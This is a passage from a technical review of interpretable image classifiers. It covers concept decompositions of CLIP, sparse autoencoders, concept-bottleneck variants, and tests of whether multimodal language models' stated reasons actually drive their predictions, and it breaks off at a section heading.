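SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues built on this idea, uses a fixed vocabulary of 15,000 concepts. These are the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, with near-duplicates removed. SpLiCE doesn't use a language model to generate concepts for particular classes, so its vocabulary is the same for every task.

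CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, which violates the fourth condition. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from each image and the average concept embedding from each concept, then rescales everything to length 1. With $z$ for the centred image and the centred concepts as the columns of a matrix $C$, it solves

$$\min_{a \ge 0} \; \lVert C a - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

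separately for every image. The first term asks the concepts to rebuild the embedding, and the second sets most of the weights to zero. Bhalla and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that 5 to 20 concepts remained per image. They ruled out negative weights because most concepts have no meaningful opposite: "day" has "night", but "tiger" has nothing. When they allowed negative weights, the rebuilt embeddings came slightly closer to the originals, but the concepts matched human captions less well.

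The results can show what a dataset contains before anyone trains a classifier on it. The method described ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". It assigned "lilac flowers" to monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation photographs in that class contain purple flowers. In CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". Bhalla and colleagues then checked the class and found that at least 70 of its 600 images showed women in bikinis, in underclothes or partly undressed. The method also picked up CLIP's own associations. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for "kimono", although every photograph in the class showed a real person.

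*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), a comparison of concept methods, describes SpLiCE as primarily a way of interpreting CLIP, since its codes are not used to train a classifier. Used this way, SpLiCE does not affect the predicted class, which still comes from the full embedding.

Bhalla and colleagues also replaced the original embedding with the rebuilt one, so that the class did come from the sparse code. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, zero-shot accuracy fell from 67% to 66% on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, from 90% to 86% on a set of everyday objects, and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. The loss was much larger in a later test by Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. They ran the published SpLiCE code on CUB's 200 bird species and measured 7%, against 47% for CLIP itself. (Their figure is the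 harmonic mean of the accuracies on two groups of classes, which is low if either accuracy is low.) One- and two-word phrases are poorly suited to telling 200 bird species apart. Bhalla and colleagues had seen the same difficulty with ImageNet's animals, and found that adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably, but this brings back the circular explanations that Label-free CBM filters out.

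SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals, by cosine similarity, than embeddings built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly "noise" without semantic content, because zero-shot accuracy stayed high. But zero-shot classification compares an image only with text, so it is a weak test for lost visual detail that no short phrase describes. The result on birds suggests that some of what was missing mattered.

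### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the embeddings instead of taking them from a list of words. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, give a typical recipe for CLIP. The encoder multiplies the embedding by a matrix, after subtracting an offset $b$, and produces one number for each feature in the dictionary:

$$h = W_{\text{enc}}^\top (z - b) .$$

Their dictionary has 32 times as many features as the embedding has numbers, so an embedding of 768 numbers gets 24,576 features. The next step, top-k selection, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding from what is left:

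$$a = \mathrm{TopK}(h), \qquad \hat{z} = b + \sum_j a_j d_j .$$

If five features have the values 3.1, 0.2, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.6 and $k$ is 2, the code keeps 3.1 and 1.4, and the rebuilt embedding is $b + 3.1\,d_1 + 1.4\,d_3$. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offset to minimise the reconstruction loss $\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert_2^2$, which requires no labels.

Ro and colleagues set $k$ to 30 but apply the limit across a whole batch rather than to each image, so a crowded picture can use more features than a plain one. They also add a second loss for "dead" features, which have stopped activating on any image. They temporarily reactivate some of these features and train them to reconstruct the error $z - \hat{z}$ left by the active ones. Older SAEs have no fixed $k$ and instead set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the rest, much as SpLiCE does.

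The features have no names after training. A person or a multimodal language model usually names each one by describing what the images that activate it most have in common. CLIP allows a shortcut, because an SAE trained on its image embeddings has directions in the same space as text. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) took a list of 20,000 common English words and gave each feature the word whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to $d_j$. The names depend on the list. Two features were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two terms to the list gave the features separate names. Removing "bridge" from the list produced the names "prague" and "lisbon".

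Looking at a feature's top images also leaves ambiguities. Ro and colleagues point out that a feature called "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to fur. To tell these apart, they shift the crop of an image by one patch and measure how far the feature's activation moves within the area both crops share. Activations tied to local detail stay in place, while those that depend on the wider context tend to jump. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which an image-level naming method may call a licence-plate feature "car" because there is a car around every plate. Their method compares the feature with text patch by patch.

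A low reconstruction loss does not show that an SAE has found the encoder's own concepts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest possible data, where every embedding is a multiple of one direction $v$. Take a second direction $u$ at right angles to $v$, and define two features that lean away from $v$ by an angle $\theta$ on either side:

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u .$$

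Adding equal amounts of the two cancels $u$ and leaves a multiple of $v$. An SAE with these features therefore rebuilds the data perfectly for any angle below 90 degrees, so infinitely many SAEs have zero error. At 80 degrees, each feature consists mostly of $u$, which never occurs in the data. Deleting one feature to test its effect would then be badly misleading, because for an embedding $a v$ it leaves an error of $\tfrac{a}{2}\tan\theta$ along $u$, about 2.8 times the length of the original embedding. Real embeddings vary in many directions and constrain an SAE much more than this, but reconstruction loss alone is not enough to choose between dictionaries that rebuild the data equally well.

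### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even if every feature had a perfect name, the remainder $\epsilon$ could make the explanation misleading. Suppose the listed features put class A ahead of class B by 0.4, while the remainder puts B ahead by 0.6. The original classifier predicts B, but the explanation gives reasons for A. The remainder cannot reverse the order of the two classes if the lead from the listed features is larger than $\lVert w_A - w_B \rVert \, \lVert \epsilon \rVert$. If the lead is smaller, an accurate explanation would list $w_k \cdot \epsilon$ as a separate item labelled "unexplained".

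How much this matters depends on the remainder's direction as well as its size. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error measures distance in embedding space and does not directly measure whether a target can still be predicted from the reconstruction. The difference between two similar sparrows may take up so little of an embedding that an SAE can drop it with almost no increase in its loss. An SAE can also lose a larger part of the embedding and still keep the information needed to classify most images. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), SAEs on CLIP explained 85% of the variance in the embeddings, and linear probes on their codes still classified 85 to 87% of images correctly among 100 classes.

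In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) measured how this omission affects predictions by replacing the original embeddings with ones rebuilt by Prisma, a published SAE for a CLIP encoder. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5% on ImageNet and from 73.3% to 69.5% on a flower dataset. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) traces some of the loss to the step that makes the SAE encoder's values sparse, which removes information about the class. For the sparsest SAEs, an ImageNet classifier trained on the encoder's values was more accurate when that step was skipped.

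An SAE can also be useful without explaining a whole prediction. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses one to constrain how CLIP's embeddings change during fine-tuning. A linear layer still predicts the class from the embedding, so the part of the embedding that the SAE doesn't capture can influence the prediction here too.

### Predicting from the decomposition

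If the classifier uses the rebuilt embedding or the code instead of the original embedding, the remainder no longer affects the prediction and so leaves no gap in the explanation. But this changes the model that makes the prediction, effectively giving it a concept layer. Two methods do this openly.

Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from about five million noun phrases taken from image captions. For each image they retrieve the 2,048 phrases with the highest CLIP similarity, then fit a sparse sum of their text embeddings to the image embedding, in nearly the same way as SpLiCE. The predicted class is the one whose name is closest to the rebuilt embedding $\hat{z}$:

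$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \cos(\hat{z}, t_k) .$$

So the class does come from the sparse code, and the remainder has no effect on it. Nothing in the procedure requires training.

This model's accuracy averaged 54.3% over 12 datasets, slightly more than the 53.7% of ordinary zero-shot CLIP. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that an embedding rebuilt from text lies closer to the class names, which are also text. Only weaker encoders gained accuracy, and the strongest ones lost about half a point to a point. Ozdemir and colleagues tested the same method on CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder and found it much less accurate than CLIP, at 46% against 53% on ImageNet and 19% against 47% on birds.

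The phrases also explain less than their number suggests. For a West Highland white terrier, the largest entries were "NOT maltese dog terrier" and "beige blanket coat", followed by "white wheaten dog". With millions of phrases available, some nearly name the class or the classes most similar to it. Unlike SpLiCE, the method also allows negative weights, so a reader has to work out what a negative weight on "maltese dog terrier" means for an image.

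Discover-then-Name, the method of Rao and colleagues, trains an SAE on CLIP embeddings of about three million captioned web images, names the features from the word list, and then trains a sparse linear classifier on the code. The prediction doesn't use the decoder, so information missing from the code cannot affect the predicted class, and losing useful information lowers accuracy. The loss in accuracy was small. With a mid-sized CLIP encoder, the model reached 79.5% on ImageNet, against 80.2% for a linear probe, and matched the probe's 55.1% on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Rao and colleagues used the same SAE for all four datasets they tried and retrained only the final classifier. The names have no influence on the classifier, so a wrong name makes the explanation wrong without changing the prediction.

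Benou and Riklin Raviv extend the idea with two SAEs, one for the whole image and one for its patches, joined by a sparse matrix of links. A reader can trace the image-level feature "street" to cars and a crosswalk at particular places in the image. The model predicts the class from the image-level code alone, with an accuracy of 78.4% on ImageNet and 54.5% on Places365. The patch-level features help explain that code but aren't used in the prediction, and because they only approximate the code, they leave part of it unexplained.

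### Sparsity from the start

Sparse CLIP trains CLIP itself to produce sparse embeddings, so it needs no reconstruction. Qin and colleagues set negative values in the final embedding to zero and made the embedding 72 times wider, for a total of 55,296 numbers. In small trials, zeroing alone reduced accuracy, and widening helped only when combined with zeroing. Top-k selection worked worse than zeroing negative values, probably because it restricted the model from the first training step instead of letting sparsity develop gradually.

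The full model trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. An average ImageNet photograph activates about 470 of its features. Zero-shot classification works as in ordinary CLIP, with sparse embeddings on both sides, so the similarity between an image $x$ and a class text $t_k$ is, up to scaling, a sum of non-negative products:

$$s_k \propto \sum_j x_j\, t_{k,j} .$$

Only the features active in both the image and the text add to the score. The class comes directly from the sparse code.

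Qin and colleagues trained an ordinary CLIP of the same size for comparison, along with a second sparse model that activates fewer features.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP | Sparser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of six general datasets, including ImageNet | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Average of six fine-grained datasets | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
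| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Classification performance did not fall on average, but retrieval got worse. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because sparse embeddings concentrate on a picture's main subject, while captions usually mention several subjects. The wider final layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and the researchers do not establish whether the small gains come from sparsity or the extra parameters.

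The Sparse CLIP paper measures interpretability with a score called Clarity. For each feature, Clarity averages the cosine similarity between every pair of images that activate it, using embeddings from OpenAI's original CLIP, and then averages over features. On ImageNet, the two sparse models scored 0.549 and 0.559, two published SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the dataset's baseline was 0.485. The comparison favours Sparse CLIP, although one of those SAEs belongs to a smaller encoder. A feature scores high when the original CLIP gives its images similar embeddings. A feature for "red" would therefore score poorly, even though anyone could name it, because red things have little else in common.

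Because image and text share the same features, Qin and colleagues name a feature by the words that activate it most. One feature responds to British banknotes, buildings and food, and its top words are mostly British cities. Another mixes dog roses with rose hips. These features reflect real regularities in captioned images, but a person writing a concept vocabulary would not always group things the same way. Qin and colleagues note that findings about the new model do not directly transfer to existing CLIP models, so explaining a CLIP model already in use requires another method.

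### A concept space for zero-shot predictions

Ozdemir and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the CVPR 2026 conference, aim to explain an existing CLIP while keeping its ability to handle new classes. Their method, EZPC, learns a single matrix $A$ with one column for each concept. Multiplying by it turns the embedding $v$ of an image and the embedding $t_k$ of a class name into two lists of concept scores, and the class score is their product:

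$$c_x = A^\top v, \qquad c_k = A^\top t_k, \qquad s_k = c_x \cdot c_k = \sum_j c_{x,j}\, c_{k,j} .$$

A concept contributes a lot when both the image and the class name score high on it. The concepts, several thousand per dataset, are those that GPT-3 generated for Label-free CBM.

Training initializes the columns of $A$ to the concepts' text embeddings and then balances two losses. A matching loss keeps the columns near those embeddings so that they keep their meaning. A reconstruction loss, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the class probabilities near CLIP's, so the model reconstructs CLIP's predictions rather than its embeddings.

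The method predicts the class from the concept scores, but the scores are not sparse, so every concept contributes to every prediction while an explanation shows the top ten. The formula also has the same weakness as the text-only classifier of Sammani and colleagues. The class score is $v^\top A A^\top t_k$, which equals CLIP's own score whenever $A A^\top$ is the identity matrix, regardless of what the columns of $A$ represent.

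In the experiments, the top concepts for a photograph of an indigo bunting included "a vibrant blue color" and "a blue body" when $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda = 100$, the top concept was "a whiptail lizard", and "a radiator cap" came fourth. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 increased accuracy on the 100-class version of ImageNet from 68.2% to 69.2%, almost exactly CLIP's 69.3%, but the explanation for the photograph no longer made sense. Matching CLIP's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts are right.

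At the settings Ozdemir and colleagues recommend, the method's accuracy was within about one percentage point of CLIP's on four of five datasets. On the full ImageNet, it was 48%, compared with 53% for CLIP. The method took 5.9 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.8 for CLIP alone. SpLiCE and the zero-shot CBM, which both solve a new fitting problem for every image, took 339 and 542 milliseconds.

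The evidence on interpretability is thinner and consists mostly of examples. Some are odd, such as "a pack of dholes" (a kind of wild dog) for the cardinal. Ozdemir and colleagues checked where two concepts were active in images of one bird, the indigo bunting. "A blue-gray body" peaked on the bird in 97% of images, while "a red face", which the bird lacks, peaked there in 2%. The test is sensible, but it covers only two of thousands of concepts.

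### A small readable head on DINO features

DINO models have no text encoder, so neither SpLiCE nor naming by the nearest word works on them directly. In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) leave the features unnamed and aim for a classifier small enough to inspect as a whole. They freeze DINOv2 and train a small network on its embeddings of image patches. For each feature, the network produces an activation map over the image, and the map's average is the feature's value. They then use an optimisation procedure to keep 50 features and assign five to each class, favouring features that correlate with the class and differ from one another. They train the small network again with that assignment fixed. Each feature's weight for a class is either 0 or 1, so a class's score is the sum of its five features.

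The model predicts the class from these features alone. The small network learns them from class labels rather than by decomposing DINOv2's embedding. The method relies on the quality of the pretrained features but does not assume that concepts already exist as directions in the embedding.

It reached 88.3% on birds, against 87.9% for the researchers' own linear probe on DINOv2, and 94.0% against 91.7% on a dataset of car models. The comparison is not quite even because the probe used only DINOv2's single summary embedding of the image, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that it was less accurate than the richer setup reported by DINOv2's developers. Still, a classifier with five features per class was at least as accurate as a probe with 768. Before the selection step, the same network with all its features reached only 78.1% on birds, so sparsity improved accuracy by about ten points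 in this case.

With so few features, a reader can compare classes directly. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features. The fifth feature for Brewer's blackbird is active on the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two apart. The map shows only where the feature is active, so the reader has to guess whether it concerns the beak's length, shape or colour.

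Zimmermann and colleagues measure interpretability with several automatic scores. One that they introduce, plausibility, is the share of the activation behind a prediction that falls on the bird or just beside its outline. It was 95% for their model and 43% for the linear probe. Another score measures how cleanly each feature separates into "on" and "off", and it was 100% for their model and 59% for the probe. A variant that predicts from the summary embedding reached 99% plausibility, but its maps have no direct connection to the prediction, and they accept that plausibility means less in that case. A high plausibility score shows that activation falls on the bird, but a feature can achieve this without representing anything a person would recognise.

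### Which methods still do without a concept layer

Most of these methods are closely related to CBMs. Only an SAE or SpLiCE run alongside an unchanged classifier is an alternative to them, and only in that setup can something outside the listed features change the predicted class. The other methods differ from earlier CBMs mainly in where their features come from and in whether training ties each feature to its name. In Discover-then-Name, Sparse CLIP and DINO-QPM, training does not tie features to their names.

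| Method | What the class comes from | Does it come from the sparse code? |
|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE beside CLIP | The original embedding | No |
| SpLiCE in place of the embedding | The rebuilt embedding | Yes |
| SAE beside a classifier | The original embedding | No |
| Zero-shot CBM | The rebuilt embedding | Yes |
| Discover-then-Name | The SAE's code | Yes |
| Local-Global SAE | The image-level code | Yes, but not from the patch-level features |
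| Sparse CLIP | Sparse image and text embeddings | Yes |
| EZPC | Scores for all the concepts | From concept scores, but they are not sparse |
| DINO-QPM | Five of 50 features for each class | From the features, with sparse weights |

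## Multimodal language models that give reasons in words

The simplest alternative to a concept layer is to ask a multimodal language model for the class and its reasons. Given a photograph of a bird, the model might reply "American goldfinch, because it has a yellow belly and a black cap". This needs no concept vocabulary or training, and it works for any class the model can recognise. The reply is also easier to read than a column of concept scores. But nothing in the model ensures that the class depends on the stated reasons. A CBM's architecture makes its explanations faithful, but researchers have to test whether a multimodal language model's explanations are.

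### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes each token from the image, the question and the text it has already written. If the class comes first in the reply, the reasons cannot have influenced it, because they did not exist yet. Chain-of-thought prompting reverses the order by asking for the reasoning before the answer. The reasoning can then affect the answer, but the image is still there too. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, give this as the reason why a chain of thought is not a bottleneck. With $x$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $r$ for the reasoning, the model draws its answer $y$ from

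$$p(y \mid x, r, q),$$

and it may ignore $r$ altogether. A text bottleneck would have to use $p(y \mid r, q)$ instead.

Suppose a model recognises a goldfinch from its general appearance. Descriptions of goldfinches usually mention the yellow belly and black cap, so its explanation is likely to mention them too, whether or not they affected its answer, and perhaps even when a branch hides the belly. A birdwatcher would find the explanation convincing, since these are good reasons for calling a bird a goldfinch.

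A model's reply may also omit the real cause of its answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied the effect of biases placed in the text or the image. The models rarely mentioned the subtle image biases in their reasoning, even if they were specialised for reasoning. In some replies, the model reasoned correctly and then abruptly switched to a different answer, which the researchers think could be a warning sign of a hidden bias.

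### Changing the image or the stated reason

One way to test a stated reason is to change the visual feature it cites and ask the question again. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. A language model identifies the visual features an explanation cites, and an image editor changes one of them. A detector and a segmentation model check that the change is mostly in the right place, and the tested model then answers the same question about the edited image. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, but the model repeated its answer and cited the strings again.

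The correct answer can stay the same after the edit. A car without headlights is still recognisable from its tyres and windscreen, so "car" remains correct, but the new explanation must not cite the headlights. A language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited image, and the tested model passes only if both do.

Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed about 60% of the tests, and the others passed 44 to 57%. Models corrected their answers more often than their explanations. After a single edit, Gemini's answer fitted the new image 71% of the time and its explanation 61%. Gemini's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced the original language model as judge. Two human annotators gave the same verdict on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic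 verdict matched theirs on 83 of those 88. All six models came out before 2026 and the questions were not classification tasks, so pass rates may differ for a current model classifying birds.

A pass is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model could recognise the edited picture afresh and describe it correctly even if the edited feature determined neither answer. Ding and colleagues accept this and count a pass only as the absence of a detected inconsistency. A failure is more informative, but the model may have failed to perceive the edit.

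In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about one image, then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its text and replaced the whole image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. They tested 800 pairs of images, mostly from mathematics benchmarks. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it received the second image from the start, but only 34.1% after a swap. When the request to check again came from the user in a new message, accuracy was 85.4%. The model could therefore read the new image, but its own sentence about checking did not make it do so.

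In these failures the model followed its earlier text and neglected the image. Yamaguchi and Nishida cite the opposite finding, that models often neglect their reasoning and answer from the image. Both can be true, because how much a model relies on each depends on the model and on how much it has written. In Shi and colleagues' tests of 32-billion-parameter models, the swap caused a drop of 48 points in the version trained for long reasoning and 18 points in the ordinary one. The presence of reasoning before an answer therefore does not show how much the answer depends on it.

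Editing the reasoning while leaving the image unchanged tests that dependence more directly. *Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) changes clinical attributes in a medical VLM's reasoning and feeds the edited text back to the model. If changing "enlarged heart" to "normal heart", for instance, leaves the diagnosis the same, the diagnosis probably did not depend on that statement. Such an edit is the verbal counterpart of an intervention on a CBM. If the CBM's final classifier is linear, the effect of an intervention can be calculated from the weights, but finding the effect of an edit on a language model requires running it again.

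*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests whether a model accurately reports how it uses two inputs, such as an image and a text. The model receives both and states which answer each would have supported alone. The researchers then supply each input separately and compare the actual answers with the reported ones. If the model reports that the image alone would have been enough, but answers differently when given only the image, its report was wrong.

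### Asking for more formal reasons

A request for reasons can also change the prediction. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on four frozen models, of which only Gemma 4 dates from 2026. Each prompt contained one or five labelled example images per class and a new image to assign to one of two, three or four classes. The images came from datasets of flowers, pet breeds, textures and everyday objects. The prompt included an instruction to use only visible evidence and no outside knowledge.

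The researchers compared five conditions. In the first, the model gave only the class. In the second, it also gave a short explanation in ordinary language, and in the third, a minimal list of visible features. In the fourth, it had to list features, give an if-then rule for each class, and state which rule the image satisfied. The fifth used description logic, a formal language for defining categories. The model had to define the classes by their visible features, record the new image's features as formal statements, and list the definitions those statements satisfied. In the last four conditions, the reply format put the explanation before the class.

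| Required output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Ordinary explanation | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| List of features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| If-then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| Description logic | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

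Average accuracy fell at every step, from 93.8% to 90.1%, but most of the drop came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B. Without it, the average fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. Each model classified 288 images per condition, so one percentage point is about three images. Requiring an ordinary explanation lowered accuracy by almost nothing, and Llama 4 Scout was slightly more accurate with one. On textures, Llama's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 86.1% when it had to use description logic. The number of examples affected accuracy more than the format did, with five images per class instead of one raising it by 7 points.

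The paper's title is therefore broader than its evidence, which mainly shows that a small model can lose accuracy when it has to write formal logic. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that teaches models to follow requests, has not prepared them to classify and write formal logic at the same time. Qwen's logical explanations scored 1.06 out of 5 for covering the main features of the image and 1.09 for specificity. The template in the prompt used placeholders such as "F1" for the features. Qwen may often have copied these placeholders instead of filling them in, which would explain such low scores.

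### What a model can judge

A second model, a small version of GPT-5, produced these scores by grading 4,608 explanations on nine scales from 1 to 5. It received the image, the possible classes and the reply, but not the labelled examples. For logical coherence, ordinary explanations averaged 4.84 and those in description logic averaged 2.97. For "local discriminativeness", which measures whether the stated features separate the chosen class from the alternatives, ordinary explanations scored 3.69, if-then rules 3.91 and description logic 3.10.

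Explanations that scored well on this scale tended to accompany correct answers. The rank correlation was between 0.30 and 0.35 for the three less formal kinds of explanation and 0.21 for description logic. Correlations of this size leave many wrong answers with good explanations, although Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues call the link strong. Part of the link may come from the judge, a model that was told to ignore whether the class was correct. If it can tell a beagle from a basset hound, it may still mark down features cited for the wrong breed.

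Three researchers checked the judge by grading 192 of the explanations, with two of them grading each one. The judge's rankings were similar to theirs for coverage of the image (a correlation of 0.74) and discriminativeness (0.66), but less so for whether every claim was visible in the image (0.38) and whether counts of things such as petals were correct (0.23). Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the 0.38 to nearly all explanations scoring close to 5, which leaves few differences to rank. Even so, visibility and counting are the two scales closest to concept faithfulness, and the study gives the least support for trusting the judge on them. When another model graded the same explanations, its counting rankings correlated at only 0.17 with the first judge's.

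A judge that checks explanations against images is still useful, especially for readers who cannot check the image themselves. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) considers people who use a VLM without access to the image, such as blind users, and may rely too much on a fluent explanation. It finds that existing metrics, designed for text-only models, poorly indicate whether a VLM's prediction is right. It proposes scoring explanations on how well they match the image and how well they distinguish the answer from the alternatives.

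But even a perfect judge of this kind could not establish that an explanation is faithful. Two models might give identical replies, answering "goldfinch" and accurately describing the yellow belly and black cap, even though one used those features and the other recognised the bird as a whole and described it afterwards. The judge would have to give both the same score. Telling them apart requires an experiment on the models, such as editing the image or the reasoning.

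### Making the text a bottleneck

Several researchers have tried to combine the readability of text with the structure of a CBM. Their methods differ in whether the image is still available to the model when it chooses the class.

*WISE* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) turns a concept layer into training text for a multimodal language model. CLIP first scores the concepts on each training image, and decision trees then select a short sequence of them. The sequence begins with concepts that are present and point to the class. If these are not enough, it continues with absent concepts that rule out similar classes. A template turns the sequence into sentences, and the researchers fine-tune Qwen2-VL to write such sentences together with the class.

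On the 200 bird species, this model reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same model fine-tuned to give only the class. Its stated concepts scored 65 for agreement with the human labels, compared with 55 for the model prompted to reason without fine-tuning. On two other datasets, its accuracy was 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than that of the class-only model.

The result is still an ordinary chain of thought, because the model generates both the reasoning and the class from the image. The template contains only concepts, so the training text excludes class names unless they are in the vocabulary. However, the text still carries information about the class, because the method uses the correct class to select the concepts. For datasets without concept labels, it initially marks a concept as present if the product of its CLIP score and its weight for the correct class is positive. CLIP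 similarities between images and texts are usually positive, so the mark depends mostly on the weight, and all images of a class start with nearly the same list. A later step removes concepts that score weakly on the particular image. A model trained on this text could still learn to recognise the class first and then list its usual concepts.

Yamaguchi and Nishida take the image away before the answer. Their method needs no training. A multimodal language model first describes the image as a set of relations, such as "a cat / stands on / moss-covered branch", and gives each one an importance between 0 and 1. It then answers from the question and the relations alone. For each relation $r_k$ it computes the probabilities of the next token, and the method multiplies them together:

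$$\hat{p}(y \mid R, q) \propto \prod_k p(y \mid r_k, q)^{\bar{s}_k}, \qquad \bar{s}_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

The stated importance $s_k$ therefore controls how much each relation counts, unlike an importance stated in an ordinary reply. Its influence is limited, because a relation with an importance of 0 still gets $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the weight of a relation with an importance of 1.

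The researchers graded the relations from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the image, relevance to the question and coverage. Across three open models and two question-answering benchmarks, average scores ranged from 2.6 to 3.5, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for a CBM-style baseline built on the same models. However, the format allows the relations to include the answer. If the question is which animal is in the picture, for example, one relation might be "a cat stands on a moss-covered branch". The second step then depends entirely on text that does not explain how the model recognised a cat.

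LangCBM, the method of *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models*, is closer to a conventional CBM. A VLM describes the visual concepts in text, and a small second stage extracts the concepts from the text and predicts the class. The VLM learns to write these descriptions through supervised fine-tuning, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning. The paper reports that LangCBM compares well with other CBMs on concept accuracy, class accuracy, and accuracy after a person has corrected concepts. A class name in the description could influence the prediction only if the extraction step passed it on, so limiting extraction to a fixed list of permitted concepts would prevent this.

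Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the list of concepts with whole captions in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. For most datasets, a frozen Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters writes five captions per image. They prompt it to describe attributes such as colour, shape and texture, and discourage it from naming the object. A filter then replaces any remaining class name or broader category name with a neutral phrase such as "the object". RoBERTa, a text-only language model, learns to predict the class from each caption without receiving the image or its embedding. They average its scores over the five captions.

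This model reached 76.9% on birds, 84.2% on flowers and 73.9% on ImageNet, where an 8-billion-parameter captioner wrote three captions per image. An earlier design called XBM, whose classifier receives the image as well as the text, reached 81.0% on birds. The two models use different components, so the gap on birds only roughly indicates how much the captions leave out.

The captions are the classifier's only input, so deleting words from them directly tests which words it used. Cagliyan and colleagues delete a phrase and measure how much the correct class's score falls. They then group similar phrases and rank the groups by their total effect, which gives each class a vocabulary without anyone having to write it beforehand. GPT-3.5 judged 92% of the bird phrases to be associated with their class, compared with 86% for VLG-CBM's vocabulary. However, it was judging whether the phrases fit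 the species, not whether they described the bird in a particular photograph.

They also added the correct class's top phrase to every caption for the 20 classes with the most errors in each of three datasets. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds, and by 12 to 13 points on flowers and CIFAR-100. The classifier clearly responds to the text, but a person correcting a caption would know only what the picture shows. The researchers chose each phrase by looking up the correct class, so it hinted at the answer and did not have to be true of the photograph.

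Cagliyan and colleagues say the design prevents leakage by construction, because no pixels reach the classifier and the classifier cannot influence the captions. That rules out a hidden numerical channel, but the captioner may still recognise the class. The filter removes only listed names, so an unlisted synonym or scientific name could remain in the caption. Even if the filter removes every name, a captioner that recognises a goldfinch may write "black cap" because goldfinches usually have one, and the classifier would use the phrase as if it described the image.

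## Accuracy with and without a concept layer

Measuring how a concept layer affects accuracy requires a comparison in which only the layer changes. The accuracy figures so far don't allow this because they come from different encoders, datasets and training recipes. On clean images with plenty of labels, most CBMs are a few percentage points less accurate than a linear probe on the same encoder, though some match or beat it. Much of the gap comes from the choice of concepts, the source of their scores and the limit on how many the classifier may use.

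### What to hold constant

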